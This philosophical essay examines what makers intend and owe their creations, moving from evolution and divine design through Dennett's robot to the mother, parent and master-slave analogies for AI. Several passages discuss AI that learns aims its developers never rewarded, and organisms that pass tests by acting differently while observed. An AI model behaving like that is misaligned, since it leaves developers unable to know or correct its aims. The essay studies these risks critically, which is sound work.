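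Foresight, like intention, can therefore be general. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. They chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't tell from the collection how often such gaps occur. But a programmer who has read it knows that her own score may contain a loophole. She may be careless if she doesn't look for one, but she still doesn't intend the particular behavior that exploits it. Lehman and colleagues also warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, which is a reason to be cautious about saying what a maker should have foreseen.

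### A creator who works through evolution

Similar questions arise about a God who creates through evolution, except that believers usually hold that God foresees everything. According to Tracy's *Divine Purpose and Evolutionary Processes*, Darwin's theory threatened to leave William Paley's designer with nothing to do, and one response was to say that God created the evolutionary process itself. In 1860 Darwin told Asa Gray that he was inclined towards a similar view, in which everything results from designed laws and the details, good or bad, are left to chance, but that it did not satisfy him.

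By 1868 Darwin had a sharper objection, based on the example of a builder who makes a house from stones that have fallen from a cliff. Natural laws explain the shape of each stone, but nobody would say the stones took those shapes for the builder's sake. Darwin thought it just as implausible that God had made pigeons vary so that fanciers could breed pouters and fantails. Yet he also saw that an all-knowing Creator "ordains everything and foresees everything". In the passage that *Darwin, God and chance* reproduces, he called this conflict as insoluble as the one between free will and predestination.

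A believer can reply that God foresaw the pouter pigeon but didn't make pigeons vary in order to produce it. This reply is weaker for God than for a human maker, because a person often accepts a side effect when she can't get what she wants without it, and an all-powerful creator would seldom have to.

A separate objection is that mutations are random, so nobody can have intended their results. Peter van Inwagen answered it in *The compatibility of darwinism and design* (2003). According to *Van Inwagen, Divine Guidedness, and the Meaning of "Chance"*, he pointed out that "chance" has several meanings. In one sense, a chance event serves no particular purpose, so it can't be part of a plan. But when biologists call mutations random, they mean only that a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would be useful. An event can be random in that sense and still have a cause, or even a purpose.

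Elliott Sober reached the same conclusion from the fact that evolutionary theory is probabilistic. In his summary of a talk, the Faraday Institute's *Naturalism and evolutionary theory*, he says the theory can be true without including every cause of the events it covers. Suppose a mutation occurs in one birth in a million, both in cold climates, where it would help, and in warm ones, where it wouldn't. Biologists can predict that about ten of the next ten million babies will have it, but not which ten. If God chose one of those ten, the total could still match the prediction. But if God supplied the mutation ten times as often in cold climates, biologists could detect the difference, and the mutation would no longer be random in their sense. So the argument leaves room only for guidance that is rare or doesn't disturb the overall pattern.

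The biologist Jerry Coyne criticised Sober's argument in *A challenge to Elliott Sober about God-guided mutations* (2012), asking whether philosophers should also write papers about how God might be influencing coin tosses to help a favourite football team. He added in *Rosenhouse on God-guided mutations again* (2012) that virtually all of science is consistent with a God who interferes rarely and undetectably. In his reply, published as *Elliott Sober responds to my challenge* (2012), Sober accepted that his argument applies to probabilistic theories generally, except possibly quantum mechanics.

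Coyne is right that this sort of consistency is easy to establish, but Sober needs nothing more. He asked whether biology shows that God never guides mutations. It doesn't, nor does it show that God ever guides them. First Things' *Chance, by Design* argues that no measurement could test whether God planned a mutation. If that is right, believers can't cite the mutation as evidence of a plan.

Biologists say that the mutations leading to sharp eyesight or intelligence were unrelated to need. As Alexander Pruss points out in *How not to reconcile evolution and creation*, they also claim that some series of mutations with such a result was not unlikely. If intelligence had been astronomically unlikely, its existence would favour a designer. But showing that a result was likely to happen by chance doesn't explain it if someone brought it about on purpose. If about sixty million people each roll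 ten dice, we can expect one of them to get ten sixes. The number of people rolling explains a lucky roll, but not the ten sixes of a woman who set her dice down by hand. Similarly, if God picked the mutations in order to produce intelligence, his choice may explain what chance and selection were supposed to explain, even if the frequencies of mutations are as biologists find them.

In *Could God Create Darwinian Accidents?*, Wilkins describes a creator who picks no individual mutations. He argues that even a limited deity could choose to create a world whose accidents happen to bring about what it wants. The problem of the dice seems to remain, since the deity chose that world for its results. Such a creator would intend the results for which it chose the world and only foresee the others. To find out whether it intended tapeworms, one would have to know whether it would have chosen the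 same world without them.

### Whether purposes pass from maker to product

A maker's intention for a thing need not become an aim of the thing. Philosophers discuss this partly by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Many philosophers think the shopper's thought about milk has original intentionality, because it would be about milk even if nobody interpreted it.

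Daniel Dennett attacked the distinction with the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine in a state that loosely means "quarter here". A metal slug of the right size and weight can put it in the same state, and we call that a mistake because the machine's designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, so the machine responds to both in the same way. If a Panamanian drinks company installs the machine to collect balboas, accepting a balboa becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that if the machine had reached Panama by accident, the state caused by its first balboa would have meant nothing until somebody saw a use for the machine.

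Dennett's opponents, who included Jerry Fodor and John Searle, could accept all this about a vending machine, so he turned to a more sophisticated artefact. A person who wants to hibernate until 2401 builds a robot to carry and protect her capsule. She will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots by itself. It forms plans she never thought of, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon her. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, then the intentionality of these plans is derived too. But Dennett argued that, on Richard Dawkins's view, our bodies are survival machines for our genes, much as the robot is for the sleeper. We can ignore our genes' interests just as the robot can ignore hers. If the robot's intentionality is derived, then so is ours, and it derives from natural selection.

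He concluded that the meaning of our thoughts depends, as the machine's does, on the role they play in a wider setting, so he thought it could be as indeterminate as the target of the frog's tongue. He did not conclude that our thoughts are unreal.

Fred Dretske thought that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was built, but could acquire it through learning, if experience gave one of its internal states a definite job that no designer had assigned. Fodor objected that there is no clear moment at which learning stops and a wrong response starts to count as an error. Dennett agreed, and added that if learning could give a state its meaning, so could selection acting on an animal's ancestors.

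Others challenged Dennett's own conclusion. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four different claims in one of his essays, including that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the paper argues that he establishes none of the four for the contents of thoughts. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Bence Nanay examines whether the argument is biologically plausible and rejects the inference from "designed by natural selection" to "derived".

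That step does look weak. A shopping list can borrow its meaning from a shopper because the shopper is already thinking about milk. Natural selection, as Dennett insisted, represents nothing, so nothing can borrow meaning from it. He was right that selection produced our capacity to think about things, but a process can produce a capacity that it lacks. Dennett would answer that the shopper's thought and the list both get their meaning from their place in a larger scheme of purposes, and that "borrowing" never involved anything more. For judging a creator, it may be enough that, on either view, the robot's maker built it to protect her and it may come to act on some other aim.

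### Evolution as the maker of human beings

Some writers on artificial intelligence think this has already happened once, when natural selection produced people. Developers of modern AI systems choose a measure of success and run a training algorithm that adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well, rather than programming each response. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training has optimised a system to do (its purpose) from what the system itself optimises for (its goal). To have a goal in this sense, a system must search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, because it does no such search.

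Their example of a mismatch is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and training can't separate the two, just as selection in a white landscape can't separate whiteness from camouflage in polar bears. A maze with blue doors and red furniture would show which it had learned.

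Hubinger and colleagues then compare this with human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which the economist Robin Hanson summarised in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Transformer's *Book Review* also picks out their remark that someone who designed the principle of natural selection would neither have intended nor expected calorie-free sweeteners. The shared argument runs roughly as follows:

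1. Natural selection favoured genes according to how many copies of them reached later generations.
2. The people who resulted don't aim at this. They like sweetness and sex, and have invented sucralose and contraception, which provide them without the calories or the children.
3. So a process that selects minds by one criterion can produce minds that pursue something else.
4. Training is a process of this kind, so an AI system may pursue something other than what its developers rewarded, and they may not be able to predict what.

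Kaj Sotala objected to the first two steps in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He imagines breeding 100 moths for pale wings. At the start, a pale variant of a gene makes up 60 per cent of the copies. All the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. The variant's share rises to 67.5 per cent, and its fitness is 45, compared with 32.5 for the dark variant. Sotala is breeding for paleness, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly he favours it, so it would be odd to say that he is breeding for fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* similarly argues that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection on all four of its main definitions.

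Sotala also doubts that contraception was a break with the past. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers. He thinks most people still pursue what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex and the care of children.

One commenter on Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* grants that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but still finds the analogy reasonable. Selection favoured dark moths in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, and the same kind of statement is true of every trait it favours. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* goes further than Sotala and says that we "can never be misaligned with it", because natural selection is just what happens.

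The comment is right if being misaligned means frustrating somebody's aim. Nobody wanted people to have as many descendants as possible, so using condoms doesn't frustrate anyone's aim. But the argument still works if "evolution aimed at reproductive success" is replaced with "genes spread because of what they did in past environments". The people who carry those genes still act on desires, and these desires can have quite different results in new environments. The third step follows from that. The reworded argument no longer implies that people have disobeyed, or that selection tried to make them want descendants and failed.

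The rewording also shows that the argument is about only one of two possible gaps. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the problem of *outer* alignment, which is the gap between what the programmers want and what they reward, from the problem of *inner* alignment, which is the gap between what the programmers reward and what the system comes to aim at.

| Case | What a maker wanted | What the process favoured | What resulted |
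|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's creatures | Jumping | Raising the block that started lowest | Toppling poles |
| GenProg | A program that sorts | Output with no numbers out of order | An empty list |
| The maze agent | Reaching doors | Reaching doors, all of them red | Perhaps an agent that seeks red things |
| Human beings, if they had no creator | Nothing | Traits that left more copies of genes | People who want sex, sweetness and children |

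Krcah and the users of GenProg had an outer problem. Their products did exactly what the score rewarded and had no evident aims of their own. Human evolution can illustrate only the inner problem, because it had no maker whose intentions the rewarded result could fall short of.

It is unclear how much one historical case shows about AI. Hubinger and colleagues modestly called their comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. A single case can prove that a mismatch is possible without showing that it is likely. People also disagree about how large this mismatch is. *Evolution Solved Alignment* counts human history as a success by evolution's own measure, because people have multiplied even though they have probably always known some means of contraception. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* replies that people regularly give up having more descendants for other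 things they value. Both observations are true, but the second matters more for the argument, because the worry is about what a mind will do when it has better means of getting what it wants.

Some writers also use the analogy to predict that the abilities of AI systems will leap ahead suddenly, as human abilities did once people had culture. Quintin Pope disputes this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that the human leap had a special cause. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it dies with them, and selection alters the next generation only slightly. Culture removed that bottleneck by letting people keep what earlier generations had learned, and Pope argues that AI training has no such bottleneck to remove. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining this one episode doesn't make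 evolution useless for other comparisons. That seems fair, since Pope's explanation concerns how fast abilities grow, and a mind can have the wrong aims whether its abilities grew quickly or slowly.

The publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book revived these disputes. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* suggests that the comparison with evolution may obscure more than it explains, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Critics have also returned to a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. He thought that people carefully bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, but that the method might fail at abilities far beyond ours.

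Breeding is closer to training in one important respect, because a breeder has an aim and can change her methods when the animals don't meet it. The silver foxes, for instance, did become tame. But a breeder can correct only what she notices, and Ofria's organisms passed his test by behaving differently during it. A developer whose system does well in every test may still not know which aim she has trained into it. If it later pursues something she never wanted, she won't have intended that result, though after so many warnings it was probably foreseeable.

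## Testing comparisons with parent and child, master and slave

Knowing what a maker intended doesn't tell us what she and her creation owe each other. People often answer that question by comparing the maker to a parent or a master. Either comparison implies a whole relationship, including parts that nobody has argued for.

### From the solar system to the atom

Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) proposes that people interpret an analogy by applying the relations between objects in a familiar case to a new one, while dropping the attributes of the individual objects. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system matches the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, but doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow.

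People don't keep every relation either. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but listeners conclude only that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons. Gentner explains that the sun's weight belongs to a connected system. The sun attracts the planets, and they revolve around it because it is so much heavier. Its heat doesn't affect the orbits. People prefer relations connected in this way, and once they accept some, they tend to infer the rest.

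This preference helps make a comparison persuasive, but it doesn't make it correct. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, warns that inferences from an analogy aren't guaranteed to be true. They have to be consistent with one another and with what people already know about the new case. Comparing the atom to the solar system shows the danger. Planets can orbit for billions of years, but under classical physics an electron circling a nucleus would radiate its energy away and fall in within about a hundred-billionth of a second. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea that electrons travel in orbits.

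Gentner was describing how people think, but one can turn her theory into a procedure for judging a comparison:

1. Say which thing in the new case stands for which thing in the familiar one.
2. List the relations that the comparison carries over, and note how they depend on one another.
3. Check separately whether each relation holds in the new case.
4. Reject any conclusion that rests on a relation that doesn't hold.

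Rejecting a conclusion at the fourth step means only that the comparison gives no reason to believe it. It may still be true for some other reason.

### Makers as parents

The comparison with parent and child involves four main relations. Parents produce a child. The child resembles them because it inherits their genes and grows up with them. They owe it care because they brought it into the world unable to survive alone. With that care, it gradually becomes independent.

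The roboticist Hans Moravec relied on the first and last of these when he called future intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time, but wrote that "like natural children, they will seek their own fortunes" while their aged parents fade away. In *Robot* (1999) he added that humans should give these machines every advantage and bow out when humans have nothing more to contribute.

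People can be said to beget machines if begetting only means making them. Moravec expected the machines to inherit human culture instead of human genes, which would make them partly like us, but a machine could learn everything people have written and still pursue aims that nobody wanted it to have. The comparison is weakest where the parents fade away. Human parents die because they age, whether or not they have children. Humanity doesn't age in that way, and if machines displaced it, the machines or the people who built them would be the cause. The comparison therefore makes an event that people could perhaps prevent look like a stage of life. An argument that the machines' lives would be worth more than ours would need premises about value that the comparison doesn't provide.

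Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, use the comparison more carefully. They consider only possible AIs that can reason, enjoy themselves and suffer much as people do. Their main argument, which doesn't mention parents, is that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them justifies it. They hold that only psychological and social differences are relevant, so an AI that matched people in these respects would deserve similar consideration.

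Schwitzgebel and Garza use a comparison with parents to ask whether owing one's existence to someone reduces one's claims on them. They imagine an owner who has built such a robot for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had. They think this is close to the case of a couple who kill their son painlessly on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. Nobody excuses the couple on the grounds that the boy had eight happy years and that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

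The excuse fails because the parents chose to create someone with interests of his own who needed their support. The owner of a robot of this kind would stand in the same relation to it, so the excuse would fail for the owner too. The argument doesn't depend on sex, pregnancy or shared genes, and adoptive parents have the same duty. It doesn't help to decide which machines, if any, have interests. If a machine has none, the comparison fails and its owner has no such duty.

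Schwitzgebel and Garza name some limits of the comparison with parent and child. An AI might be capable of mature judgement from the start, and so have no childhood to be guided through. Its maker might also choose its character, or even how happy it normally is, which no parent can do. They suggest that a god and its creatures may then be a better comparison. A person running a simulated world with conscious inhabitants, for example, could alter their personalities, send them disasters and bring back their dead. These differences don't weaken the maker's duty, because a maker who can decide how happy her creature will be is responsible for more than a parent is.

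Some readers doubted that parental duty rests on reasons at all. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), parents' special care for their children is a deep, hormonal impulse rather than a product of philosophical principles. People feel a similar impulse towards things that look and act like them, so designers who want robots to have the standing of offspring should give them expressive faces and only four limbs. Most people give little moral thought to octopuses and their relatives, even though these animals are very intelligent.

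This is a plausible prediction of how people will behave, but it is weaker as an objection to the duty, since a father who feels nothing for his baby still has to feed her. Schwitzgebel and Garza share the worry and recommend designing AIs that provoke reactions suited to their real moral status. Chopra (2015), in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, accepts the comparison and extends it to blame. Our own children's moral failures bother us more than other people's do, so he expects makers to let pleasure or disappointment in their creations affect what they think they owe them. They may well do so, but a child who disappoints his parents is still owed care, so the comparison doesn't justify makers in being less generous.

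AI developers have recently compared their models to both employees and children. In the "constitution" it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to an employee but notes that Claude doesn't consent as a person does, can't quit and isn't paid. It uses the comparison to describe a standard of conduct, that of a conscientious professional, and not to justify the work by a contract or wages. Anthropic thus marks clearly which relations hold, but this leaves a gap, because consent and pay are much of what makes it fair for an employer to give orders. Anthropic concedes that their absence could be a serious ethical problem if Claude has moral status. In an interview with *Time*, Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the writing of the document, compared her position to that of a parent whose six-year-old turns out to be a genius and would see through any dishonesty.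 Her comparison covers guidance and honesty, but developers would have to say separately whether they also mean to let their models grow independent, as parents do with their children.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, reverses the roles. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said of AI (Fortune, 2025). At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people could not keep machines subservient once the machines were cleverer than they were. He wanted people to stop picturing themselves as the boss, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He said developers should instead give AI a "maternal instinct" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

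He chose mothers because he knew of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He has since repeated the proposal in interviews. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting AI mothers instead of AI assistants because one can fire an assistant but not one's mother.

| Relation | Mother and baby | Superintelligent AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| The first is more capable than the second | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
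| The first brought the second into existence | Yes | No, people would have made the AI |
| The second's distress moves the first to help | Usually | Only if developers manage to build this in |
| The first cares because natural selection favoured caring | In large part | No |
| The second grows up and runs its own life | Usually | Not obviously |

Saying that a baby "controls" his mother overstates his influence. He cries, she feeds him and he stops, so he affects what she does and gets feedback about it. But she decides where the family lives, and she takes him for injections that he would refuse if he could. People with no more influence over the AI than a baby has over his mother might be safe and well fed, but they would decide very little for themselves. A mother normally gives up her power as her child grows. If the AI stayed more capable than people, the comparison would give no point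 at which it would do the same.

The fourth relation poses the biggest problem for Hinton, because it explains the third. According to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025), he said himself in December 2025 that the arrangement works because evolution "put a huge amount of work" into letting the baby control its mother. Mothers who responded to their babies left more surviving children, who inherited the tendency. An AI has no such history. Its developers would have to train it to care, and training can instil an aim that merely coincided with the intended one, as it could with the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. Natural selection has left such loopholes too, since a reed warbler will feed a young cuckoo that has already destroyed her own eggs.

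Maternal instinct doesn't guarantee care in humans either, since people have at times limited their families by infanticide. Hinton admits that nobody yet knows how to give a machine such an instinct, and urges researchers to start working on it. His comparison therefore describes a worthwhile goal but doesn't show that developers can achieve it.

He has a better argument that the care would last. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* quotes him as saying that most such AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This argument requires only that the AI care about people. If it wants people to live, it has a reason to keep wanting that, whether or not it resembles a mother in any other way.

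Hinton also said that if the AI doesn't parent him, it will replace him. But the AI could also be like a trustee, who may manage money for someone who doesn't understand it and has to answer to a court for what she does. This comparison includes accountability, which the comparison with a mother leaves out, though the court would be of little use if it couldn't overrule the trustee.

Other objections concerned the roles themselves. TechCentral.ie's columnist objected to the assumptions about women. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the AI company World Labs, told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong and that she wanted AI to preserve human dignity and agency. Her complaint is about the role Hinton gives people, since a baby has little dignity or agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the proposal as a simplified version of his own, in which AI systems could pursue only the objectives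 people gave them. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the necessary guardrails, but submission belongs to the boss-and-subordinate picture that Hinton wanted to abandon.

### Ants that steal workers

The comparison with master and slave implies that one party owns the other, commands it and overrides its will. The third implication is the important one, because only an agent has a will to override. A carpenter owns her hammer and the hammer does what she makes it do, but she isn't its slaveholder, because it has no wishes. So if something is called a slave, we need to know whether it has goals before we ask about its master.

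Entomologists have spoken of slavery in ants for about two hundred years. *Enslaved ants* (Czechowski and Godzińska, 2014) cites an estimate by D'Ettorre and Heinze that not many more than 60 species, or about 0.5 per cent of known ants, raid the nests of other species and carry off the young. When the captured young emerge as adults, they learn the smell of the raiders' nest and treat the nest as their own, cleaning it, rearing the brood and finding food. Some raiding species can do none of this for themselves and would die without their captives.

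The captive ants are as likely to have goals as other worker ants, but it is hard to identify anything they want that the raiders override. The raiders don't give them orders. The captives do the same work they would have done in their original nest, and they have learned to recognise the raiders' nest as home. Observers have seen captives defend that nest against attackers, fight free members of their own species, and follow the raiders to pick up dropped brood.

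Some captive ants do act against the raiders, and Czechowski and Godzińska collect the evidence under the heading of slave rebellion. In one laboratory study, captive workers killed or threw out up to two thirds of the raiders' female brood. A weaker raiding colony makes fewer raids, so the killing may protect free colonies nearby, which may include the captives' relatives. Natural selection could therefore favour the behaviour even though captives hardly ever reproduce, which an earlier theorist had argued made this impossible. The explanation doesn't require any ant to resent her position.

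The details fit human rebellion poorly. A captive that bit one raider was friendly to the others, and the attacks never grew into a general revolt. In another laboratory experiment, hungry colonies of raiders and captives ate their youngest brood first, whichever species it belonged to. Most of the youngest happened to be the raiders', so the raiders were weakened. Czechowski and Godzińska classify this as "sabotage", though the colony was only eating its brood in order of age. Keeping colonies in a laboratory may also cause some of the conflict. One specialist reported that colonies of the raiding ant *Polyergus* lasted for years in the field, but captives kept indoors almost always turned on the raiders.

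In a forest in eastern Poland, groups of captives had moved into small nests around a large colony of *Polyergus* ants. The raiders carried 2,000 to 3,000 of them back to the main nest in a single afternoon. The captives showed no sign of resistance, contrary to what a comparison with slavery would suggest.

The ecologist Joan Herbers (2007), in *Watch Your Language! Racially Loaded Metaphors in Scientific Research*, wanted biologists to give up the term "slave-making ants", partly because the comparison is inaccurate. The ants don't breed their captives or auction them, and a young raider queen has to invade a host nest and take it over, which has no counterpart in human slavery. She also objected because people kept asking her whether the ants had anything to do with human slavery, and because she found it hard to imagine a young Black student feeling drawn to a science that calls parasitised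 insects slaves.

Herbers proposed "pirate ants", since pirates also take captives and force them to work. This name is hardly more accurate, because pirates override their captives' wills as much as slaveholders do. She admitted that it was imperfect but said she would rather have audiences associate her work with Captain Jack Sparrow than with Simon Legree, the brutal slaveholder in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. A writer for the University of Kentucky Department of Entomology (2013) used "kidnapper ant", which at least describes the raid and doesn't suggest that anyone owns the workers afterwards.

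Other biologists have preferred a comparison with farming. Colonies raided by one North American species seem to survive without lasting harm. Milius reported in *Science News* that the biologist James Hare asked whether these ants were enslaving or farming, and answered that they were stewarding their resources. "Stewarding" implies both sustained use and restraint for the sake of the future, but the evidence supports only sustained use.

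In *Problematic terminology in Myrmecology* (2024), Ramalho appealed to ant researchers to help find replacement terms. Alfred Buschinger, who spent much of his career on these ants, defended the old term in a comment on the appeal. He wrote that new names confuse beginners, that nobody can enforce them, and that anyone searching the existing literature has to know both names. He added that "pirate ants" had not caught on. His defence doesn't require the comparison to be accurate, since a technical term can work as a mere label. Renaming does cause practical problems, but biologists have accepted them before. After critics in the 1980s objected to the word "rape" for animal behaviour, biologists switched to "forced copulation", and Herbers found only one article title in three leading journals since 1982 that still used the old word.

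It is hard to tell how many biologists object to such terms. Rice, Tumber-Dávila and colleagues (2025), in *Terminology in ecology and evolutionary biology disproportionately harms marginalized groups*, analysed answers from 795 people in those fields. Almost half agreed that the fields contain harmful terms, and about 15 per cent disagreed. The participants volunteered, and people with strong views were probably more likely to do so. In any case, a survey of how terms affect people doesn't test whether the comparisons are accurate, because a comparison's accuracy need not determine whether it hurts anyone.

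### Rebelling against the genes

Richard Dawkins called bodies "survival machines" for genes, and ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* by saying that we alone on earth "can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". These descriptions don't fit together well, because a tyrant's subjects can rebel but a machine can't, since it has no will of its own.

Critics, among them the neuroscientist Steven Rose, accused Dawkins of believing both that genes determine what we do and that we can defy them. In the 1989 edition he answered that genes have a statistical influence on behaviour, which other influences can modify or reverse, and that people rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't justify the word "rebel". Genes don't give orders or override a will that a person already had, because her wants developed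 partly through their influence. A woman who takes the pill so that she can enjoy sex without having a baby is acting on desires that genes helped to produce. Dawkins's sentence literally means that people can satisfy their wants in ways that leave fewer copies of their genes, which is true and can be said without describing genes as tyrants.

### Clocks, databases and variables

Engineers use "master" and "slave" for pairs of devices in which one directs the other. The earliest case Ron Eglash found, in a 2007 article on the terms' history, was a 1904 description of an astronomical clock in Cape Town. The usage then spread to circuits, disks and databases. Khan (2021), in *A call to eradicate non-inclusive terms from the life sciences*, counted papers from 2000 to 2020 and found that such terms were becoming more common in biology too.

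A device has no will, so when "master" and "slave" are applied to devices, they can mean only that one sends signals and the other follows them. Plainer words can express this, and sometimes more. In 2020 the developers of the database program MySQL replaced "master" and "slave" with "source" and "replica", from which a beginner can also learn that the second database is a copy of the first.

Comparisons with master and slave can also mislead by suggesting that dependence runs only one way. In the very accurate clocks that William Shortt designed in the 1920s, a master pendulum swung in a near vacuum with almost nothing to disturb it. A slave clock counted the seconds and, every half-minute, triggered the small push that the master depended on to keep swinging. The slave in turn depended on corrections from the master's motion to keep accurate time.

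The German physicist Hermann Haken brought the same vocabulary into mathematics. In the 1970s he developed a theory, based at first on the laser, of how many parts produce a pattern together. One of its main results is the "slaving principle": when some quantities in a system change slowly and others adjust quickly, the fast ones soon follow the slow ones. The simplest example has a slow variable *u* and a fast one *s*:

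d*u*/d*t* = *au* − *us*

d*s*/d*t* = −*bs* + *u*²

The left-hand sides are the rates at which *u* and *s* change. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 100. Because *b* is large, *s* needs only about a hundredth of a unit of time to adjust, and *u* hardly moves in so short a time. So *s* quickly settles near the value that makes the second rate zero, which is *u*²/*b*. One can put this value into the first equation and do without *s*:

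d*u*/d*t* = *au* − *u*³/*b*.

Growth stops when *u*² equals *ab*, or 100, so *u* settles at 10 and *s* at 1.

"Enslaved" fairly describes *s* in one respect. If a disturbance raises *s* from 1 to 2, *s* returns within a few hundredths of a time unit, and *u* dips only from 10 to about 9.9. If a disturbance lowers *u* to 5, *s* drops almost at once to about 0.25 and then rises only as fast as *u* recovers, which takes about two and a half time units.

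But *s* also limits how large *u* grows. Without it, a *u* that started at 0.1 would pass 10 after about 4.6 time units and reach about 2,200 after ten. The level at which *u* settles depends on how fast *s* decays. If *b* is 200 instead of 100, *u* settles at about 14, while *s* still settles at 1. The shorter equation no longer contains *s*, but its term −*u*³/*b* is the effect of *s* on *u*. Haken understood this and wrote of "circular causality" between a pattern and its parts, but the word "enslaved" describes only half of that relation.

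### Serving machines and owning robots

The novelist Samuel Butler worried that people would become slaves to their machines. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, he wrote that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day and that more of them were "bound down as slaves to tend them". He thought machines would eventually be to people what people are to horses and dogs, and he called for the machines to be destroyed immediately. Readers still disagree about how serious he was. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machines out of the same fear.

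A stoker who shovelled coal into a steam engine for twelve hours a day served it in one sense, since it would have stopped without him. But the engine didn't own him, give him orders or want him to stay. If anything overrode his will, it was the factory owner, or the poverty that left him no better job. Comparing the engine to a master attributes the employer's command to the engine, and a reader who accepts the comparison may blame the wrong party. Butler's comparison with horses and dogs is better because it conveys dependence. People did come to depend on machines, as they depend on wheat, even though the machines had no aims.

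The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be slaves. She had worked on a humanoid robot that was little more than a head and a torso, and people who saw it felt that unplugging it would be like killing it. According to Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*, she wrote a paper against this reaction called *Just an Artifact*, which attracted no attention, and later chose a more provocative title. In the resulting chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she explains that by slaves she means "servants you own", not people you own. She argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it would be wrong to let anyone think that robots are persons. She thinks humanising robots leads people to give them resources and responsibility that belong with human beings.

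Bryson keeps ownership and command, but denies that her robots have a will to overbear. Without that third relation, very little of slavery is left, and her robots are closer to the carpenter's hammer. The chapter's title still suggests that they have such a will. Bryson told *Imaginary Worlds* that she regrets the title because she could not break the associations of the word "slave". In 2021 she added a note to Bryson (2015), in *Clones should not be slaves*, saying that the metaphor might now seem insane, but that it was fairly common in electrical engineering when she chose it.

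Bryson writes in her abstract that we determine robots' goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. This claim also needs qualifying, because a system made the indirect way can do something its maker never chose, as the researchers in digital evolution discovered. Her conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on the claim, because an owner can be responsible for what her dog does without having determined it.

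The Conversation (2018) discussed Bryson's phrase alongside the work of people already exploring rights for robots, and took it as evidence of a wish for ever better slaves. The philosopher David Gunkel objected in *Robot Rights* (2018) that the word "slave" carries the history of slavery with it, and that owning slaves also affects the owners. Both objections apply to Bryson's title at least as much as to her argument.

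Bryson was writing about robots without humanlike minds, and she holds that nobody should manufacture beings to whom we would owe more. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving an AI with such a mind lower standing because it is someone's property would be about as odious as human slavery. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides could agree about every particular machine once they knew whether it had interests. They disagree about how to prepare for the possibility that one does. Bryson wants designers to leave out the traits that would give a robot moral claims, while Schwitzgebel and Garza ask what designers would owe a robot if they included those traits.

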